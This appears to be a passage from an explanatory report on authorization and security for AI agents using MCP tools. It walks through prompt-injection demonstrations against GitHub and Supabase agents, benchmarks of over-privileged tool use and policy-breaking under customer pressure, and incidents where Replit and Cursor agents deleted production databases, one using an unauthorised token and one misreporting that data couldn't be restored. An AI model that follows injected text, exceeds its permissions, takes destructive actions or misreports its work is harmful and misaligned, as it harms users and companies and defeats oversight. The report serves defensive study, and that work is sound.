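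Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. In 90% of them, the application's code never referred to a session number, and only 2.5% stored application data under one. Few servers therefore need to replace sessions with handles. Kale's claim depends on how many servers check who owns the identifiers they already use, which the survey did not measure.

A similar problem arises when a server pauses a task, for example to wait for approval, and gives the client a record of the task to return later. Pik warns that someone could change the amount or the recipient in that record before it reaches the server again. Zavodchik and colleagues recommend cryptographic checks to detect such changes. The shop could also keep the refund amount in its own database and give the client only a reference to it.

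Checking who owns a handle also helps if injected text gives the model a stranger's handle, because the server will reject that handle. The check can't help if the text leads the model to misuse the customer's own basket, since the handle and the token then belong to the same customer.

### The GitHub demonstration

In May 2025, a demonstration on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, showed a model using one person's authority at another's request. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with one public repository, or code collection, and several private ones. The user had connected Claude Desktop to his GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The attacker posted one containing instructions for an agent.

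The user then asked Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent read the attacker's issue, retrieved information from the private repositories, and put it in a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. The information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and his plan to move to South America.

This attack used only legitimate tools, unlike tool poisoning. The authority came from the user, since heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* says the server "works on the user account". The request came from a stranger who could post an issue but could not access a private repository. GitHub's servers checked whether the user could read his own repositories and write to the public one, and he could do both.

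Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs suspects that many users choose "Always Allow", and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that checking every call becomes a burden. MCP recommends that a person be able to deny any call, which is the closest it comes to checking whose text prompted the call.

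Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server. It suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session and enforcing the limit with software that watches the tool calls. This would have blocked the leak even if nothing detected the malicious text, but it would also stop a developer from using the agent across two related projects. DevClass reports another proposal, to show the agent only text from people who can already change the repository's code. The agent would then miss many useful bug reports written by outsiders.

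In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks a common and damaging kind of leak. However, the check would probably have missed most of what leaked in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like an access token.

The demonstration used only one model, which is now old. Later Claude models resisted malicious tool descriptions far better in Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 tests, so the same issue might well fail against them. But a current agent with the same access would still have the authority to leak the files, and only the model's judgement or a user reading the confirmations would prevent a leak.

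### The Supabase demonstration

Two months later, the security company General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack on Supabase, a service that hosts databases for applications. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises the attack. A company keeps its customers' support tickets in a Supabase database, which also has a private table of access tokens for other services. A developer asks the coding application Cursor to list the latest tickets. One ticket contains an attacker's instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the private table into the ticket's messages. The attacker then reads the tokens in his ticket.

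Three people could have handled that ticket, and their permissions were very different. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets them out:

- The customer could create tickets and messages of his own.
- A human support agent could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables.
- The developer's AI agent could run any command on any table.

Even a gullible human support agent could have read the same text without causing harm, because they had no access to the tokens. The text became dangerous when a program using the company's most powerful account read it.

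Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also disputed that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, the database's rules about which records each account may see. Supabase said these rules remained fully enforced but acknowledged that the MCP server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The two descriptions can both be true, because the database correctly applied its rules to an account that they did not restrict, much as Tymshare's operating system did with the compiler.

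Supabase had tried to protect the model by surrounding query results with warnings not to follow commands inside them. It also experimented with using other models to detect dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It advised developers never to connect agents directly to production data (the live records of real customers).

Supabase also offers a read-only mode. Willison points out that this would have stopped the attacker from getting the data out through the ticket, since the agent could no longer write to it. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in this mode, because the agent can retrieve private data and reveal it in its answer. In the demonstration, that answer would have gone to the developer, so the attacker would have needed another tool to send the data out.

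When the July 2026 revision appeared, Supabase welcomed a feature that lets a tool ask the user for confirmation partway through a call. Its examples were confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data. The demonstrated attack deleted nothing, so a confirmation limited to deletions would not have stopped it.

### Why correct OAuth does not cure it

OAuth, the standard behind MCP's access tokens, lets a server check that a client may perform certain operations for a particular user. In both demonstrations, the client had that permission. A token does not record whose text led the model to make the call, so a server can validate the token correctly and still carry out a stranger's request.

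The July 2026 revision of MCP does not change this. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, reviews the revision's six authorization changes and finds that they apply established OAuth practice to MCP without introducing fundamentally new concepts. OAuth rules help with the proxy and token passthrough, where ordinary code makes a mistake that other code can check for. But when a model reads a malicious bug report, all the credentials can be valid, so those checks may not catch the problem.

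In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, argues that the problem lies in the model itself and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, as Tymshare fixed its compiler, by making the code state whose authority it is using. They can't do the same with a model because it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C concludes that developers can reduce the risk but should not expect to remove it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

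He recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the GitHub agent could not have opened the private repositories after reading the stranger's issue. The agent at the company using Supabase could only have created tickets and messages, as the customer could. This would have prevented both leaks even if the model had followed the malicious instructions.

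The rule resembles Tymshare's first fix, in which the compiler used the customer's authority to write the customer's output. But the compiler was ordinary code that would choose the right authority every time. A misled model might choose the wrong one, so software outside the model has to track whose text the model has read and lower the privileges accordingly. The rule also makes agents less useful, since it would prevent a developer's agent from reading a public bug report and then fixing the same bug in a private repository.

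Three months earlier, Supabase had recommended a more flexible design called CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), at least for companies that run the whole system themselves. CaMeL divides the work between two models. One plans the actions from the user's request, while the other reads untrusted text and cannot call tools. If a user asked for the open issues on GitHub, the planning model would never see the attacker's instructions, so they could not add a step that opened a private repository. David C also cites the Google and ETH Zurich research behind CaMeL as early work on mitigating prompt injection through design. So his claim that models are inherently confusable is compatible with building a system where a confused model can do less damage.

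The separation protects less when the user asks the agent to do whatever a bug report says, because the plan then has to depend on text a stranger wrote. The returns assistant is in a similar position, since its instructions come from the customers whose requests the shop needs to check. Under the NCSC's rule, the assistant would have only the privileges of the customer in the conversation. It could request a refund on that customer's own order, and the order system would decide whether to pay.

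## When does an agent have more power than its task needs?

The returns assistant needs its four tools. If it can also cancel orders or edit prices, a mistake or an attack can do more damage, and the customer gains nothing. Excessive agency means giving an agent more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025), part of its list of risks for language-model applications, covers any damaging action that the model's output can set off, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause may be text injected by a stranger or the model's own mistake.

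### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP traces the problem to three root causes, and a system can have more than one of them:

| Cause | In the returns shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality: the agent has tools it doesn't need | The refund server also offers a tool for cancelling orders, left over from a trial | Remove the tool |
| Excessive permissions: a tool can do more in other systems than its job requires | The order-lookup tool only reads orders, but it logs in with an account that can also change prices | Give it a read-only account |
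| Excessive autonomy: the agent takes high-impact actions without an independent check | The assistant pays refunds of any size by itself | Have staff approve large refunds |

Fixing one cause is sometimes enough. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email through a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email leads it to search the inbox and forward what it finds. The developer could have prevented this by using a plugin that can only read mail, giving it a read-only login, or requiring the user to press "send". The returns shop can't remove its assistant's refund tool, because paying refunds is the assistant's job, so it has to rely on approvals and on checks in the order system.

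An honest mistake can cost the shop as much as an attack. Suppose an order record gives the purchase date as 04/03, meaning 4 March, and the model reads it as 3 April. On 18 April it approves a refund because it counts 15 days since the purchase, when 45 have passed. The shop loses the price of a kettle even though nobody tricked the model. A 30-day check in the order system would stop this refund as well as a fraudulent one.

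OWASP therefore advises developers to put authorization in the systems behind the tools instead of letting the model decide what it may do. This advice would matter less if models reliably used only the authority they needed. Several studies in 2026 tested whether they do.

### Choosing the stronger tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow the principle of least privilege, which says a program should have only the authority its task requires. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three with more authority than the task needs. Any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can submit the change through the normal HR process, which validates and logs it, or write directly to the employee database and skip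 the validation.

The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The researchers counted the scenarios in which the agent used a stronger tool within five turns, before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

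Agents mostly turned to stronger tools after a failure. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after a single failed attempt in 13 and after two in 35. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on a separate benchmark from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. That isn't very surprising, since these tasks contained nothing harmful to refuse. Training on tool choice worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

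The benchmark's measure is lenient in one respect. Once an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, switching to a stronger one no longer counts against it, although each ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and counted every use of a stronger tool. They also tried two aids: an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry before escalating, and a label on each tool showing how much privilege it carries. The results for the five larger models:

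| Model | Used a stronger tool: no aid | Used a stronger tool: both aids | Finished without one: no aid | Finished without one: both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

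With labels alone, several models tried more of the ordinary tools but still escalated. The instruction prevented more escalation than the labels did, probably because it included a direction to retry. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone produced at least as many safe completions as the instruction and labels together.

Claude had a low escalation rate but also a low completion rate. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. In the returns shop, the customer would then have to wait for a member of staff, which is annoying but much better than an agent overriding the order system. All of these models have newer successors, which may escalate less and complete more tasks.

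### Calls nobody asked for

An agent can also use ordinary tools for things the user didn't request. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models and 720 requests in areas such as banking, healthcare and online shopping. If a customer asks a banking agent for her balance, the agent needs only one call. If it also fetches her transaction history and card details, it makes three times as many calls as it needs.

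This ratio, averaged over all requests, ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3's ratio was low partly because it also left out calls it needed. The wording of the request had a larger effect than anything else the researchers varied. Precise requests produced almost no excess, while vague versions of the same requests produced a ratio of about 2.7.

Zhang and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. If leaving out a needed call is *r* times as bad as making an unneeded one, an agent that minimises its expected loss will make any call whose chance of being needed is above 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 4, the threshold is 20%, so the agent makes many calls that are probably unnecessary. A vague request pushes more tools over the threshold. The researchers present this as an interpretation that fits their results, and they did not show that AI models calculate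 this way.

They also tried five kinds of prompt to reduce the excess:

- A list of exactly the permitted tools brought the ratio down to 0.96, and the agents still made 95% of the calls they needed.
- Telling the agent to ask for clarification brought it to 1.09, but agents made only 74% of the needed calls, since the test gave no credit for a question.
- Prompts about staying in scope and minimising access gave ratios of 1.42 and 1.18, with 89% and 86% of the needed calls.
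- Having the agent restate the user's intention first didn't help.

The exact list worked best, but whoever writes it has to know in advance which tools the request needs. When the researchers added spare tools to the list, the agents used them roughly in proportion to the number added. Asking agents to justify each planned call slightly increased the excess. Asking them to justify the calls and then delete the unjustified ones reduced the ratio from 2.28 to 1.68 on the less precise requests, but the agents also deleted some calls they needed.

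Human judges rated 340 of the extra calls and found 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. People welcomed the additional information more often when the request was vague. In the returns shop, fetching a customer's whole order history breaks no refund rule, but it gives the model more private data that injected text could later lead it to leak.

Unrequested actions are more serious when they change things. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and one was a backup of login credentials. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the backup.

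### Can an agent set its own limits?

A developer might let the model write its own list of permissions before it starts work. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, the model saw the instruction and the files and had to state which files the agent could read, change or run. The researchers compared its answers with permissions that people had reviewed. They also ran programs to check whether, under the permissions the model wrote, the agent could still do its work and whether an attack would succeed.

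Leading models often wrote policies that both left out permissions the task needed and granted access it didn't need, sometimes to sensitive files. This is worse than being only too cautious or only too generous, because a developer can't correct it just by asking for a looser or stricter policy. More reasoning didn't fix the problem. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, so some settled on policies that were too broad and others on policies too tight to work.

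Models did better when they worked in two steps, first simulating the task to find every permission they might need, then reviewing each one and removing those they couldn't justify. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often against every model tested. OverAct reports a similar gain from deleting calls, but not from merely explaining them.

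Agents also overstep limits set by others. *DelegationBench* (2026) summarises tests of four models in which agents acted without authorization in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection, so a company that defends only against attackers will miss many of these cases.

### Permissions left open after use

A permission can be necessary at one step of a task and excessive at the next. The returns assistant needs the refund tool until it has paid the customer. If the tool stays available while the assistant writes its email, a misleading message could lead it to issue a second refund.

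*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of leftover authority. Its basic unit is one unneeded permission available during one step. For example, a task might read a file, change a setting and send a message, with each step needing a different permission. An agent that holds all three permissions throughout has two unneeded ones at every step, for a total of six. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission also expires after its step, the total is zero.

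The researchers applied the measure to 12 scripted workflows of four to seven steps:

| What the agent holds | Average total | Part left over after use |
|---|---|---|
| Every permission in the area, throughout | 117.3 | 13 |
| Every permission the task needs, throughout | 26 | 13 |
| Each permission from its first use onwards | 13 | 13 |
| Each permission only during its step | 0 | 0 |

Choosing a better initial list of permissions removes most of the excess but none of the leftover part, which disappears only when permissions expire. The scripts fixed every step in advance, so these totals follow from the design and don't predict how agents behave.

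Yu and colleagues also ran a small test with an actual model, Qwen2 7B, which had to read, draft, send and archive an email. After the approved email went out, the model received a fake delivery receipt containing a request to send a second email to an outside address. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs with the fake receipt. The second email went out in all nine runs where the permission to send was still open and in none of the three where it had expired. The model completed the legitimate steps every time.

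The experiment used one small, old model on one task, and the expiring permissions relied on the researchers knowing exactly what each step required. But it shows that a permission can expire without stopping the work, even when the model is tricked. Similarly, an order system could close a refund tool's permission after paying the refund.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything. According to SFist (2025), it had also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

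The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The agent's permissions are easier to establish. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its restore system and added a planning-only mode. The separation and the planning-only mode protect a customer even if the model fails to follow an instruction again.

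A similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026, Hackread reported in *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding application Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company that hosted them. The agent had been doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026).

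The model made at least two errors when it guessed that deleting a volume was a sensible repair and used a credential that nobody had given it for the job. But an account on bubbles.town also lists several faults outside the model. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, yet it could also delete production storage. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data. If the token had been limited to domains, the attempted deletion would have produced an error message.

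The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* cautions that some details come from the chatbot, and says the company eventually got its data back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Neither case involved an attacker. The PocketOS agent behaved much like the agents in ToolPrivBench, which turned to a more powerful tool when an ordinary one failed. Two incidents are too few to show how often this happens, but they confirm that it happens outside simulations.

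### The case for broad access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents are valuable because they can carry out tasks flexibly, which tempts developers to provide many tools and credentials from the start. An agent that has to stop for each missing permission saves its user less time. Broad access is also easy to grant. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one common type of GitHub token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open.

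As a compromise, an agent can ask a person for permission each time, but users may approve requests out of habit. The same paper cites a vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, though many of those requests were probably fine. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's automated approval check reduced the number of requests but missed 17% of a test set of 52 overeager actions.

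Restrictions can also change how well agents do their jobs. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under company-style security policies that limited their network access, file access and administrator rights. The effect on performance and cost varied by model. The environment enforced these limits without telling the agents, which may have made the work harder, because an agent that doesn't know about a restriction discovers it only when an action fails.

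Unlike those general policies, limits fitted to a particular task may do little harm to an agent's work. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that divides work on a land boundary dispute among several helpers. An untrained model gave each helper a whole folder, while a model trained to grant precise permissions gave each one only the files it needed. The agents finished all five rounds with the narrow permissions and four of five with the broad ones. This single case is too small to show that narrow permissions improve results, but they didn't hinder the work here. OverAct's exact tool lists also did little harm to the work.

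The objection is therefore strongest where nobody can tell in advance what a task will need. This is often true of coding agents, since each job is different, and AuthBench suggests that models can't yet write dependable permissions for themselves. A returns desk handles the same kind of request thousands of times, so the shop can see which tools the work uses and remove the others. Some requests, such as returning half of a gift set, will still fall outside the assistant's four tools, and the shop can pass those to staff.

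## Can an agent be talked or led into breaking business rules?

The returns assistant can still pay a refund on day 45, despite the 30-day rule, even if it has only the permissions it needs and the customer has logged in to her own account. An access token's scope is too coarse to prevent this, so the rule holds only if the model follows it or a program checks it. The same is true of most rules about prices, eligibility or the order of steps.

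### Rules in the prompt and rules in the code

The easiest place to put such a rule is in the model's instructions. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), which presents an IBM system for enforcing company policy, describes compliance that depends on the model as "inherently probabilistic". Before every tool call, the model has to remember the rule, recognize that it applies and get the facts right, sometimes while a customer argues for an exception.

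*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) distinguishes permissive tools from self-enforcing ones. A permissive tool carries out any well-formed request, while a self-enforcing tool first checks the request against the business rules and returns an error if it breaks one. With a permissive cancellation tool, an airline's agent can cancel a booking that the fare rules don't allow it to cancel, then tell the customer that the cancellation succeeded.

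The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, as an airline agent. It completed 29.6% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 8.0% on all five attempts. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. A live agent gets one attempt, and staff can't tell from the log whether it succeeded.

### The τ-bench family

Those airline tasks come from a family of benchmarks that began with *τ-bench* (2024). Each domain has databases, tools that act on them, and a written policy for the agent to follow. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. The first version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). Its successor, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom support tasks in which the customer can also use tools.

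The main measure of reliability is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If *c* of *n* trials succeeded, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C counts the ways to choose *k* trials. For example, if an agent handles a refund correctly in 3 of 5 trials, both trials succeeded in 3 of the 10 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 30% even though a single attempt succeeds 60% of the time.

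*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) states that an agent that violates any policy rule scores zero for the task, even if it gives the customer what they asked for. The scoring misses some violations, because an agent can skip a required confirmation and still leave the database in the right state. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports violations in 52 of 239 retail runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. In most of these violations, the agent relied on a single "yes" from the customer to make a second change, which a lenient reader of the policy might accept.

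Scores on the older tasks have risen a lot. *τ³-Bench*, from Sierra, the customer-service agent company behind the benchmark, reports that text agents that use reasoning score about 85%. It also adds a harder banking domain in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of these tasks, and on only 40% when the researchers gave it the right documents. The top score has since doubled to 51.3%, achieved by Qwen3.8 Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, since it may have left something undone. But an agent that misreads a dispute policy even when given the right document will sometimes pay money it shouldn't.

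### Customers who press for an exception

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulated customers in τ-bench, who don't set out to cheat, with ones who do. The IBM team selected 20 airline cases in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, and built 30 retail cases around a new rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions. Their system reads the company's policy, plans a misleading account of the facts, and talks to the agent. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out the forbidden action.

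GPT-4o broke the rule in 70.0% of airline attempts, compared with 42.5% when the simulated customer asked without a plan. A dishonest customer can also try again, so the researchers reported the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) when *c* of *n* test attempts succeed. With four attempts, GPT-4o broke the rule at least once in 85% of the airline cases. On the retail rule, GPT-4o failed in only 2.5% of single attempts, but Qwen2.5 70B failed in 31.7%.

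Many of the successful attacks relied on a false statement about the booking, such as a claim to have bought insurance. The agent accepted these statements, although the airline's own records could have shown whether they were true. Nakash and colleagues tried repeating the relevant part of the policy before each of the agent's turns. This helped more than repeating the whole policy or telling the model that the policy takes priority over the customer, but attacks still succeeded in more than 80% of cases when four attempts were allowed. Their attackers had the full policy, which some companies don't publish, and the models tested are now old.

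Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 and 2026 as retail agents with 33 tools. The simulated customer pursues an outcome that the policy explicitly forbids, using a plausible story and changing its approach when the agent resists. It can't see the policy, so it has to work out the policy's limits by talking to the agent. The last two columns of the table show the results with the same persistent customer after the researchers added one of two kinds of check to the agent.

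| Model | Customer who simply asks | Persistent customer | Persistent customer, after an honest request | Persistent customer, coded checks | Persistent customer, checks by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% | 27% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% | 27% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% | 31% | 28% |
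| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% | 35% | 33% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 48% | 64% | 37% | 35% |

These failure rates somewhat overstate rule-breaking because they also count agents that refuse permitted requests. The simulated customer often makes such a request after it has tried all its tactics.

The most surprising result is in the third column, where the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request, such as naming someone to collect an order, and then made the forbidden one in the same conversation. The failure rate rose by 17 percentage points on average. Longer conversations alone didn't have this effect, and resending the whole policy to two of the models just before the forbidden request made no difference. Hashemi Rad and colleagues conclude that the first request builds trust.

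### A free trip and cheap tungsten cubes

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes what can happen when a business system relies on the model to enforce a price rule. Tenable built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code tool for making agents. The company filled the agent's records with invented customers and card numbers and gave the agent restrictive instructions. Customers were supposed to be able to change details such as their travel dates or number of guests.

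The action that updated a booking could write to every field in the record, including the price. Tenable's testers got the agent to change a price of $1,000 to $0. The agent had permission to make the update, and the system behind it never compared the new price with the company's price list. To prevent this, a company could limit the update action to dates and the number of guests, and have the booking system calculate the price.

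The same agent also revealed other customers' card details. Tenable had given it an action that fetched one booking at a time, expecting this to limit each customer to a single record. When a request listed several booking numbers, the agent ran the action once for each, and nothing checked that the bookings belonged to the person asking. A shopping basket's state handle needs the same ownership check.

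Tenable, which sells software for securing AI systems, advises companies to limit an agent's write access to particular fields, even if that means splitting up their data stores. Tenable built the faulty agent itself, so the test shows that the mistake is easy to make but not how many companies have made it.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop with real goods and real customers in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. The shop lost money, and employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

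In the second phase, newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. AllMind's *Project Vend* notes that the model also gained customer-records software, a view of the stock, and a second agent that acted as chief executive. CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI* reports that discounts fell by roughly 80% after the chief executive agent arrived. With so many changes at once, it's hard to say how much of the profit came from better models and how much from better supervision. The Decoder reports that the shopkeeper could still be manipulated.

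Selling a cube below cost was more a bad business decision than a breach of a fixed rule. But if a company wants a minimum price, its checkout software can reject any sale below that price, so the company doesn't need a second agent to enforce it.

### Turning a written policy into checks

A company can place such checks in front of tools it can't easily change. Before a call that would alter a record, a small program reads the proposed arguments and the current database, then either allows the call or rejects it and tells the model why.

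Reddy and colleagues wrote four of these checks for the τ²-bench airline. With them, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test. Nearly all of the improvement came from the check on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It was right all 161 times it rejected a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time. The retail tools already enforced their own rules, so checks added little there.

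*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on the same airline tasks. Its checks blocked 33 calls, including 14 ineligible cancellations, 8 compensation payments of the wrong amount, and 6 forbidden changes to basic-economy bookings. The success rate rose by 15 percentage points, and the share of runs with a wrongful change to the database fell by 19 points.

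Writing checks by hand takes time, and someone has to update them whenever the policy changes. NOMOS, the system that Yu, Kim and Choi built, compiles them from the written policy:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list, such as whether the customer has confirmed, and to the tools that the condition should govern. It does this five times.
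3. Ordinary code repairs or rejects rules that could not work, then keeps those that most of the five runs produced.
4. The surviving rules become a program that checks each call without consulting a model. It relies on tool results and the customer's own messages, and disregards anything the agent merely claims.

The third step was necessary because 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the retailer had a structural defect. For example, one policy clause required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the customer had been authenticated, so no conversation could have started.

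A rule can also run correctly but enforce the opposite of the policy. A telecom company's policy said to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers caught the faulty rule by replaying old conversations through the rules. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

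They then tested the compiled rules with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, so that the compiled rules weren't used to evaluate themselves.

| | Airline, no checks | Airline, compiled checks | Retail, no checks | Retail, compiled checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-changing calls that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
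| Runs that succeeded | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that succeeded without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The changes in the middle row are small enough to be chance. In the airline test, the agent also made only a third as many changes to records, because the checks blocked so many. Missing customer confirmations accounted for 61% of the blocked airline calls and 84% of the blocked retail ones. Acting without a "yes" is a breach, but it often costs the company nothing. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without checks fall to 36.8% and 13.6%. The compiled checks still help under that reading, but less.

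Just over half of the remaining retail violations fell under two policy clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One of these clauses governs where a refund may go. A missing rule causes no error message, so a person still has to compare the finished list of rules with the policy.

The coded checks in TACT-Bench achieved much less, lowering the failure rate by about 8 percentage points on average. One reason is that they had access only to the call, the database and earlier tool results, while some violations were apparent only from the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) proposes the alternative of having a second model read the conversation and judge each call. It argues that when coded rules look for keywords in a conversation, a customer can accidentally evade them by phrasing things differently.

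In TACT-Bench, checks by a second model lowered the failure rate by about 9 points, only slightly more than coded checks did, and they served honest customers less well. A combined score, which credits an agent for refusing forbidden requests only to the extent that it also completes related permitted ones, rose by 8.6 points with coded checks and 2.0 with the second model. Yu, Kim and Choi built their own version of PolicyGuard and found that it made conversations 74% longer on average.

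When code lacks a fact it needs to enforce a rule, the company can often supply it. For example, if the shop lets a manager approve late refunds, the refund tool can't verify an approval that the customer only mentions in the chat, but it can look up one that the manager has recorded in the order system. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* with a system that records which messages, tool results and approvals could have influenced each action. A rule can then require an earlier approval or block a message that depends on a secret file. They add that their guarantees don't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

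### When every step is allowed

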